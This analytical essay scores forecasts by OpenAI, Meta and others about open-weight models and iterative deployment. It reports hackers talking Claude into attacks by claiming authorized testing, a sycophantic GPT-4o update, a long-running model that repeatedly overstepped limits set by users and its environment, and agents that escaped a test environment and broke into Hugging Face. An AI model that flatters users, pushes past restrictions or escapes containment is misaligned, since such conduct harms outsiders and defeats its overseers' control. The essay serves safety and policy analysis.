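|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2020 | An API will let the developer respond to misuse | OpenAI finds and cuts off real offenders | November 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, March 2023 | Everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Leading developers stop publishing weights, and governments stop defending the practice | March 2026 |
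| Sutskever, March 2023 | Doing great harm with the models will be easy | Someone uses an open model in an attack that does damage on a new scale | End of 2027 |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, July 2024 | Llama will lead the industry from 2025 | A Llama model tops an independent ranking | End of 2025 |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Most developers will mainly use open models | A broad survey finds that they do | July 2026 |

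Zuckerberg gave the 2025 date himself. Sutskever gave a timeframe of "a few years" for his first forecast and "at some point" for his second. The scorer read "a few years" as three.

### OpenAI's three reasons for an API

When it launched its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models behind it. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, while an API would let smaller companies use the models too. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse, because nobody can adjust access to a model that people have already downloaded.

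The first reason held up because customers did pay, though not enough to cover OpenAI's costs, and the company projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. The second was accurate in 2020 but later stopped being true. *Open-weight models*, a running list of studies by Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models of a year or less before. Small businesses don't need their own graphics cards, since hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks run open models and sell access to them, so a developer can publish its weights without shutting out customers who want an API.

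The third reason is the safety argument. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its maker would deal with misuse. OpenAI cut off applications that produced spam, harassment or astroturfing. Its monitoring also found the unexpected abuses of GPT-3 that it reported in 2022.

The clearest success in responding to misuse came later. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting OpenAI. This claim is counterfactual but strong. The forecast that an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse is "borne out".

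A stronger forecast, that closed models would reduce misuse overall, is "undecided". A banned hacker can switch to another model, and nobody counts those who do. An API also does not prevent misuse. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that had mostly used Claude, a closed model, often after persuading it that they were doing authorized security tests.

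### The missing details of GPT-4

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights but published a paper describing the model. In March 2023, its 98-page report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The next day Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to The Verge, as Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*.

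Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He told the interviewer that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected that to change as models became more powerful. He was unusually frank in ranking safety second, which makes it hard to call that reason a rationalization.

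The safety argument is also weaker for technical details than for weights, because details such as a parameter count can't be used to write spam. They mainly help rivals build a similar model, so withholding them protects the public only indirectly, by slowing down developers who might be less careful. It may have slowed them somewhat. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis that uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. There is no way to test how long it would have taken if OpenAI had published the technical details.

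Secrecy can also hurt safety. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic, told The Verge that people who don't know what data a model was trained on can't predict where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever accepted that this criticism had merit and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that reason. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thought OpenAI had good reasons but that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

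### Sutskever's prediction and gpt-oss

In the same interview Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". He argued that because models were growing more powerful, at some point it would be easy to do a great deal of harm with them, and it would then make no sense to give them away.

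Less than two years later, after Sutskever had left OpenAI, its chief executive disagreed with him in public. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

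Altman did not say that the risk of misuse had fallen, but the competition had changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a strong open-weight model, and Altman admitted that it had reduced OpenAI's lead, as Fortune (2025) reported when OpenAI announced plans for its own open-weight model. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that such a model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or the API. If competition was the main reason OpenAI hid GPT-4's details in 2023, it was probably also the main reason it published weights in 2025.

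OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. It was weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI released through its API two days later. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. A downloadable Qwen model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published in July was probably also better than gpt-oss-120b. It scores 145.8, although the two models' margins of error overlap.

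In 2024 OpenAI had said that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the modifications a malicious person might make, including fine-tuning, since anyone can retrain an open model. OpenAI reported that it had done this with gpt-oss. Its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, and found that even these did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's rules require extra safeguards. They also compared these versions with other open models and concluded that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

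This test is much better than anything OpenAI did before announcing GPT-2 because it covers what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. But OpenAI both ran it and judged the result. It also covers only the techniques of 2025, and people can keep improving the model for as long as copies exist. The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as GPT-2's staged release, in which each step looked small compared with the last.

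Sutskever's prediction about opinion is "contradicted" as of March 2026. By then OpenAI itself had published weights, and months later the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, still said open-weight models brought "real benefits". In July 2026 Microsoft, Mistral AI, Palantir and other big technology companies signed an open letter on open models, which Cybernews cites as a sign that the industry wants more of them. A scorer who reads "a few years" as five would have to wait until March 2028. Some opinion has been moving in Sutskever's direction since the summer.

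### Meta's two letters

In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open source was the best path for AI. He compared AI to operating systems, where open-source Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that large companies developed. He expected the release to mark the point when most developers began to use mainly open models, and he expected Llama to become the most advanced family of models in the industry from the following year. He also argued that open models would be safer, because more people could examine them and large institutions could use them to keep smaller bad actors in check. He thought publishing weights would cost Meta little, since selling access to models wasn't its business.

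The forecast about Llama is rated "contradicted". Models from OpenAI and Google have the highest scores for 2025 in Epoch AI's index, and the leading open models of early 2026 came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

The forecast about developers is "undecided", though the evidence for it is better than Meta's own retreat would suggest. Cybernews describes a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year. The online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from closed models (Claude and OpenAI's Codex) to Chinese open-weight ones and reported that its coding costs fell by 90%. SAP, the German software company, replaced some of its most expensive models with open ones. These plans and individual cases don't establish that most developers had come to rely mainly on open models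 by July 2026. If most developers do come to rely on them, companies other than Meta will be largely responsible.

A year after the first letter, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took his caution as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Meta did so with Muse Spark, a proprietary model released in April 2026, but in August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights.

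Zuckerberg's 2025 letter fits both decisions and would have fit almost any others. He did not name an ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish, or say how Meta would look for one, so his stated reason is "untestable". Others could challenge OpenAI's test of gpt-oss because it had a stated threshold that the model could have failed.

Muse Spark's score is at least consistent with the idea that withholding weights would make a difference. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1, about five points above GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, the best open-weight model available on the day Muse Spark was released. If Meta had published the weights, Muse Spark would probably have become the strongest downloadable model. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would have had the same reason to keep it closed.

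### How long closure lasts

Closing a model limits misuse only until someone releases an equally capable open model. OpenAI accepted this in 2024, when it told the US government that the best AI capabilities at the time "will eventually proliferate widely". Several researchers have since measured how long that spread takes.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | Time taken to match GPT-4 | More than a year |
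| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking ability of open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of two recent open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

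Epoch AI's method explains part of the spread. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This standard is generous, because Epoch AI recalculates the scores from many random samples of the test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI requires the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

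Epoch AI also says that even these figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading closed companies also don't always release their strongest models, so outsiders may not be comparing open models with the best closed ones.

For misuse, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could manage to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. A second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as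 Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because the test used fewer simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching them, so success there does not mean success against a well-protected company.

AISI says the lag is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have an equally good open model, which nobody can switch off. The lag has shortened since 2025, and its length is easier to estimate than how people use the time. In April 2026, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive work. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models would reach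 that level between August and November 2026. AISI warns that it can't predict from its measurements whether they will.

### Misuse of open models

Attackers are using open-weight models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026) described a China-linked group that combined ARTEX, a freely available attack program, with DeepSeek's model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group targeted more than 200 organizations in under two weeks, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had breached nine of them. A person directed the work throughout, and a Google researcher noted that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human direction. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks,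 Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, although the increase could have other causes.

It is less clear whether open weights were necessary for any of this. ARTEX can also work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and hackers have used Claude in similar ways. CrowdStrike refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", which could mean a hosted service or a downloaded copy. If the group was using a hosted service, someone could have cut it off, and the case is weak evidence about open weights. ARTEX itself better illustrates how hard it is to recall something after release. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies kept circulating, including a commercial edition.

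Open models have also helped defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Keeping its models closed had not stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping. Philip Rathle, an executive at the database company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had turned to open models because it couldn't get access to good enough closed ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

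The sharpest disagreement is over what would have happened if criminals had obtained Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, later treated such warnings as forecasts and scored them. He argued that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August, had reached the level of Mythos, and that after more than a month there was little public evidence of change. A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by his judgement but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted whether "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

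Lambert was right to demand a forecast that could fail, but he may have started the test period too early. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, released in August, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. That would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If so, nobody has yet published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and a quiet September would not have tested Wiblin's warning.

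The weaker forecast, that people would use open models in real attacks, is rated "borne out", while Sutskever's stronger forecast, that it would become easy to do a great deal of harm, is rated "undecided". Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. Lambert replies that finding such an attack is only one step, since the criminal must still get victims to visit a malicious website.

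### Has the dangerous level only just arrived?

Defenders of closure can accept most of this record and still maintain that Sutskever was right on the main point. He predicted that models would eventually become dangerous enough to justify secrecy, and he never claimed that the models of 2023 already justified it by themselves, so events before that point can't refute him. OpenAI took the same view in 2024, when it wrote that the difference in safeguards between open and closed models had "limited consequences" because even its most capable models were not especially risky. Publishing gpt-oss in 2025, after checking that it stayed below a stated level, fits that position.

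Several developers now act as if the threshold is close. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

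These companies had been among the strongest supporters of open weights, so their reversal is better evidence than another warning from OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn money from closed models. It is still weak evidence about the danger itself, because the Chinese companies were also responding to their government. Tencent's approach suggests an option that Sutskever's prediction left out, which is to publish a model after removing some of its dangerous abilities. But Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says no current method removes the risk completely.

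If the danger begins around 2026, the defence can't explain why OpenAI needed to withhold GPT-3 in 2020, except as practice or as a precaution against being wrong about the date. The commercial reasons, which OpenAI listed first in 2020 and Sutskever ranked first in 2023, explain those decisions without the safety reason. The prediction also can't be tested if the threshold is always slightly ahead of current models, so the defence's supporters should say which model will cross it.

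Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate. Once independent tests find that an open model matches it, a scorer can wait a year and then look for attacks that did damage on a scale security specialists had not seen before. If there are none, the most likely excuse will be that defenders repaired their systems before the open model caught up. A scorer can check that excuse by looking at the many hospitals, small firms and local governments that are slow to install updates. If attackers with an open model as strong as Mythos leave even those mostly unharmed, the repairs can't be the whole explanation.

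## Releasing models step by step so that society can adapt

OpenAI's main safety argument for releasing models early is that releasing successive models to the public lets it learn from their use and gives society time to adjust, an approach called iterative deployment. This argument depends on OpenAI being able to change or withdraw a model after millions of people have started using it, which it can do because it keeps its flagship models on its own servers.

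OpenAI made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. It wanted to deploy weaker systems first so that the world would not have only "one shot to get it right" with AGI. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It would also let them decide what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI thought most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so it preferred learning quickly from experience to planning in the abstract.

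This reversed the company's earlier preference for caution before release, of which GPT-2 was the main example. In its March 2025 safety post, OpenAI attributed the change to its new expectation that progress would be gradual. If the next model resembles the current one, problems with the current one provide useful information, which a company misses if it keeps the model in the laboratory. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

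The change also shifted the burden of proof, as Brundage had feared, because a developer who sees release as a safety measure has to justify delaying it.

| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment reveals failures that laboratory tests miss | Someone documents serious failures that came to light in use and that the developer's formal tests had missed | November 2026 |
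| People and institutions use the time to adapt and regulate | Binding rules and practical safeguards are in place by the time the risks they address appear | November 2026 |
| Gradual release avoids having only one chance | OpenAI catches and undoes each serious failure before it does lasting damage | November 2026, as an interim check |

OpenAI gave no dates. In 2023 it wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because models empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race.

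### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through.

| Check before the full release | Result |
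|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | No test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI based its decision on the good numbers despite its experts' unease. It later called this "the wrong call".

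The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rates the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. The ratings combine several signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believed that this change and several others, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

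OpenAI finished the full release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) confirms that widespread user complaints preceded the rollback. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

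The forecast that deployment reveals failures is scored "borne out" here because the release exposed a failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a better test could probably have found the failure before release. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. They had not turned that work into a test that could stop a launch, which OpenAI promised to do after the rollback.

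The small trial further complicates the argument. It was already a deployment with real users, but OpenAI missed the problem because it was measuring whether people liked the answers. A developer learns little from releasing a model to the public if it measures the wrong thing.

OpenAI also learned from the episode that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This is the best evidence for the doctrine, because no laboratory test can show what hundreds of millions of people will choose to do with a product. But the discovery came late for some users. Georgetown Law's policy brief *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* responds to a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after consulting a chatbot.

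### The long-running model of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI built a model that could work alone for very long periods, and announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some of its staff access and monitored what happened. The model repeatedly overstepped limits set by its users and computing environment. OpenAI's existing tests had not shown this because they were meant for models working on shorter tasks. The new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually given up.

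OpenAI paused internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, reports what it did next:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions through long sessions, since it had been forgetting them.
- It built a monitor that reviews a whole session, where earlier controls had judged each action separately, and that can stop the work and alert the user.
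- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

Researchers then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access some weeks before the post and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

This case supports the first forecast better than the GPT-4o update does. The failures depended on how long the model worked, and a company can't easily test for behaviour that appears only in long sessions until it has a model capable of them. The verdict is again "borne out". But OpenAI is the only source, and it published no counts. Its replay also reused the situations that had inspired the safeguards, so the result gives little evidence about new kinds of failure.

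Two details fit the doctrine less well. At least one of the failures happened during an internal benchmark test, so ordinary use didn't expose it. That failure also had effects outside OpenAI. The company quickly undid the model's action, but outsiders had already seen the result and begun to build on it. The consequences were harmless, perhaps even useful to those outsiders, but they show that withdrawing a model doesn't undo all its effects.

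The blogger thezvi distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment. A company that lets only a few people use a model can be much bolder, because it has better options if something goes wrong. The 2026 pause is evidence for closed deployment, but it doesn't directly support releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people, the practice OpenAI adopted the doctrine to defend.

### Could any outcome have counted against the doctrine?

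OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It would have been easy to reach that conclusion whatever had happened.

| Outcome of a release or trial | How a supporter can read it |
|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Moving gradually kept the model safe |
| Something goes wrong and the company fixes it | Use revealed what the tests missed |
| Something goes wrong and outsiders are harmed | The company learned a lesson that it could only learn from reality |

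OpenAI has also used the third reading. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that at a New York Times conference on 18 November, Altman called the break-ins by the company's agents, including July's at Hugging Face, lessons in a learning process. He said that the only known way to make the technology safe was to confront reality. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he also called the Hugging Face break-in a complete mistake but defended the strategy.

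Iterative deployment is an odd defense of the break-in, because the agents escaped during a test and harmed outsiders even though the public had no access to the model. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested a dangerous product without adequate supervision and then hidden information about what happened. OpenAI disputes this. If the allegation is right, OpenAI lacked ordinary containment, which a company should know it needs without first harming anyone.

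OpenAI's internal pause adds little support for the doctrine because failures were likely whether or not the doctrine is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial of a new kind of model turns up an unforeseen failure 90% of the time if the doctrine is sound and 85% of the time if it is not. After seeing such a failure, someone who was 50% confident in the doctrine should move to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%. The critics also expected failures, but they doubt that the failures will stay small enough to correct. The useful evidence is therefore how bad each failure is and whether the company's repairs prevent the next one.

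At least three outcomes would count against the doctrine. One is a failure that an available, easy-to-run test would have caught, which partly describes the GPT-4o update. Another is the same kind of failure happening again after the company says it has learned from it. The Hugging Face break-in may be an example, since it happened in the same month as the July post and again involved agents going beyond the limits of their environment. How much it counts depends on whether the repaired safeguards were supposed to cover that test. A third is damage that the company can't reverse.

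OpenAI's own tests of the doctrine are much vaguer. When it promised in 2023 to change course, it did not say how much harm would make it do so. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI to get its benefits (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he also said he would not restrict access even if that guaranteed there would be no large hacks or fraud, but he called catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control, unacceptable. By that standard, only a catastrophe would clearly refute the policy, and by then it would be too late for the refutation to be of much use.

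OpenAI's actions after July are more informative than its description of the doctrine. Altman called the Hugging Face episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In September, Altman expected that companies like his would have to slow their releases until their controls caught up, as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported. Events did count against the pace of deployment, but OpenAI treated them as reasons to improve its safeguards and never publicly as reasons to doubt step-by-step release.

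### Rules, jobs and the pace of releases

The second forecast is about people outside the company. OpenAI was optimistic in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), writing that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". It expected daily life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant", and recalled that not much about the world changed when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test by conversing convincingly like people.

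The public may be calm because it has adapted or because it hasn't noticed the change. OpenAI wrote in the same post that the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do was "immense". People who still think of AI as a chatbot or a better search engine haven't had much chance to prepare for agents that work alone for days. Scoring the forecast therefore requires evidence of what people have done to adapt.

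Lawmakers have done a fair amount, though slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the version that became law in 2024 added rules for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's duties in an amending package called the Omnibus. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and voted the next year to delay its planned February 2026 start. California's law on the most capable models, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, took effect in January 2026.

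The narrow forecast that governments would begin to regulate is therefore "borne out". The postponements make it harder to say that governments used the time well. A delay can be a form of adaptation if lawmakers find that companies need technical standards before they can comply, but it also means that labs release new models before the duties written for older ones apply.

This forecast is partly about OpenAI's own conduct, because the company releases models early so that society has time to regulate them and then opposes many of the regulations. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that AI at roughly that year's level should face minimal new regulation and "certainly" not a "50-state patchwork". This view is defensible, since fifty sets of rules could burden small developers and one national law might work better, but it put OpenAI in opposition to much of the regulation then being written in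 the United States.

Independent audits provide another dated measure. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later that year. It has since used outside testers for particular models. In November 2026 it announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, to evaluate its models independently. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* dates the announcement to the day California sued. The announcement came three years and nine months after the first statement and four months after the break-in.

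Evidence about jobs is harder to use. Economists at Stanford have followed the employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, most recently in August 2026, and they think AI is hurting these workers. Other economists dispute the cause, because high interest rates or a correction after overhiring could also reduce junior hiring. Settling the cause would not be enough to score the forecast, which is about whether workers, employers and schools adapt to the effects of deployment. If hiring fell and then recovered as young people moved into other work, that would be evidence of adaptation, while a fall that continued for years would suggest that the warning had not helped them.

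In late 2025 OpenAI admitted that AI's effect on jobs had been hard to anticipate and recommended that companies and governments measure it. In June 2026 it still listed AI literacy, education and the "workforce and economic transition" among its policy priorities (OpenAI, 2026). The company evidently doesn't think society has finished adapting.

Meanwhile, GPT-4o alone received five major updates between its launch in May 2024 and April 2025, about one every ten weeks. Most adjusted its personality and helpfulness, so their number exaggerates how much people had to adapt to. Growth in what models can do is a better measure. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that within a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and that it expected AI to do tasks of days or weeks "soon". Eight months later, it was describing safeguards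 for models that act on their own over days or weeks, whereas the EU needed more than three years to turn a proposal into a law.

OpenAI's own leaders have expressed doubts. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman said on *The Tonight Show* that he worried about the rate of change and that it was possible to imagine "us getting that wrong", meaning the effort to give people time to adapt (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman admits AI might be moving too fast*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, goes further in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), where he gives his own views. He points to the urgent effort to repair the software flaws disclosed in October, and predicts that another dangerous ability will soon require another such project. He expects these emergencies to overlap, and much AI policy to be made in the middle of them. The 2023 picture, by contrast,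 was of people deciding calmly what they want while little is at stake.

The broad forecast, that people and institutions would use the time to prepare adequately, is "undecided". The rules exist but are late, and nobody has shown that the most affected people are keeping up.

### The world that nobody observed

The claim that early release gave society more time to adapt is counterfactual. Testing it would require observing a world in which OpenAI kept ChatGPT private and released something much stronger years later. Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because if one developer had held its models back, its customers would still have been exposed to other developers' models.

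Early release starts society's preparations but can also make dangerous models arrive sooner, so its overall effect could be good or bad. thezvi argues that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a rush of interest and spending on AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and turn it into a product company. He adds that if everyone gets used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, that habit influences other developers too. In 2023, OpenAI listed an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment.

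Let S be the date when society starts to prepare seriously and D the date when a dangerous model arrives. Society has D − S to prepare, so early release helps only if it moves S earlier by more than it moves D earlier. Here are three cases with invented dates.

| Case | Preparation starts (S) | Dangerous model arrives (D) | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 2023 | 2030 | 7 years |
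| Late release, slightly slower progress | 2029 | 2035 | 6 years |
| Late release, much slower progress | 2029 | 2037 | 8 years |

Changing the arrival date by two years is enough to reverse the conclusion, and nobody knows the real dates. The table also assumes that society starts preparing only once it can see a product. Researchers might have persuaded governments to start earlier, although the slow response to ChatGPT is a reason to doubt it. The verdict on this part of the doctrine is "untestable".

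Supporters often make their case easier by comparing early release with the worst alternative. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that when the company launched its first API, the team debated whether to keep its systems out of the real world until they were completely finished. According to Infobae's Spanish account, he called that option "the most frightening world possible", but few critics want it. A company can choose a policy between switching on a finished system all at once and releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people. It can give the model to its own staff, then to a few hundred outside organizations, then to paying customers, and wait at each stage. OpenAI did something like this with its long-running model. The evidence for learning from use also applies to these intermediate policies, and they might give society more time.

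### Does a mild past predict the next model?

The third forecast, that gradual release avoids having only one chance, has held so far in that OpenAI could correct its known mistakes. It replaced the GPT-4o update within days, and it paused the long-running model and repaired its safeguards. Nothing it has done has yet caused damage too severe to allow a second chance. But the forecast is about AGI, so the verdict is "undecided".

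Critics object to using this record to predict what comes next. thezvi argues that AI is improving exponentially, so a developer who waits for visible harm before reacting will react too late. He expects "phase changes", points at which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. Greater ability could make safety methods fail at the same moment that it lets models do much more damage.

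Even without a phase change, a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release carried an independent 10% chance of disaster, a company would still get through twenty releases without one about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Twenty releases without a disaster therefore can't rule out a 10% risk on the next. This calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk. If later models are more dangerous, the record of earlier ones is even weaker evidence that they are safe.

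The critics also doubt that several layers of protection provide several separate chances to prevent harm. OpenAI combines safety training, testing, monitoring and enforcement so that all of them would have to fail before something went badly wrong. thezvi replies that the same skills would help a model get past most of these layers, so they could all fail together. He suggests counting them as perhaps one extra chance when the stakes are high.

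OpenAI's reply depends on progress being continuous. If the next model is only a little more capable than the last, it should fail in similar ways, and a company that watches closely can correct it. The reply is stronger than it may sound, because it can hold even if some failures are unforeseen, as long as no single failure is too large to survive. thezvi accepts the strategy at present levels of ability, with proper precautions, provided the company also uses deployment to find out when to stop. He regards it as mainly a business decision that happens, for now, to be good for safety as well.

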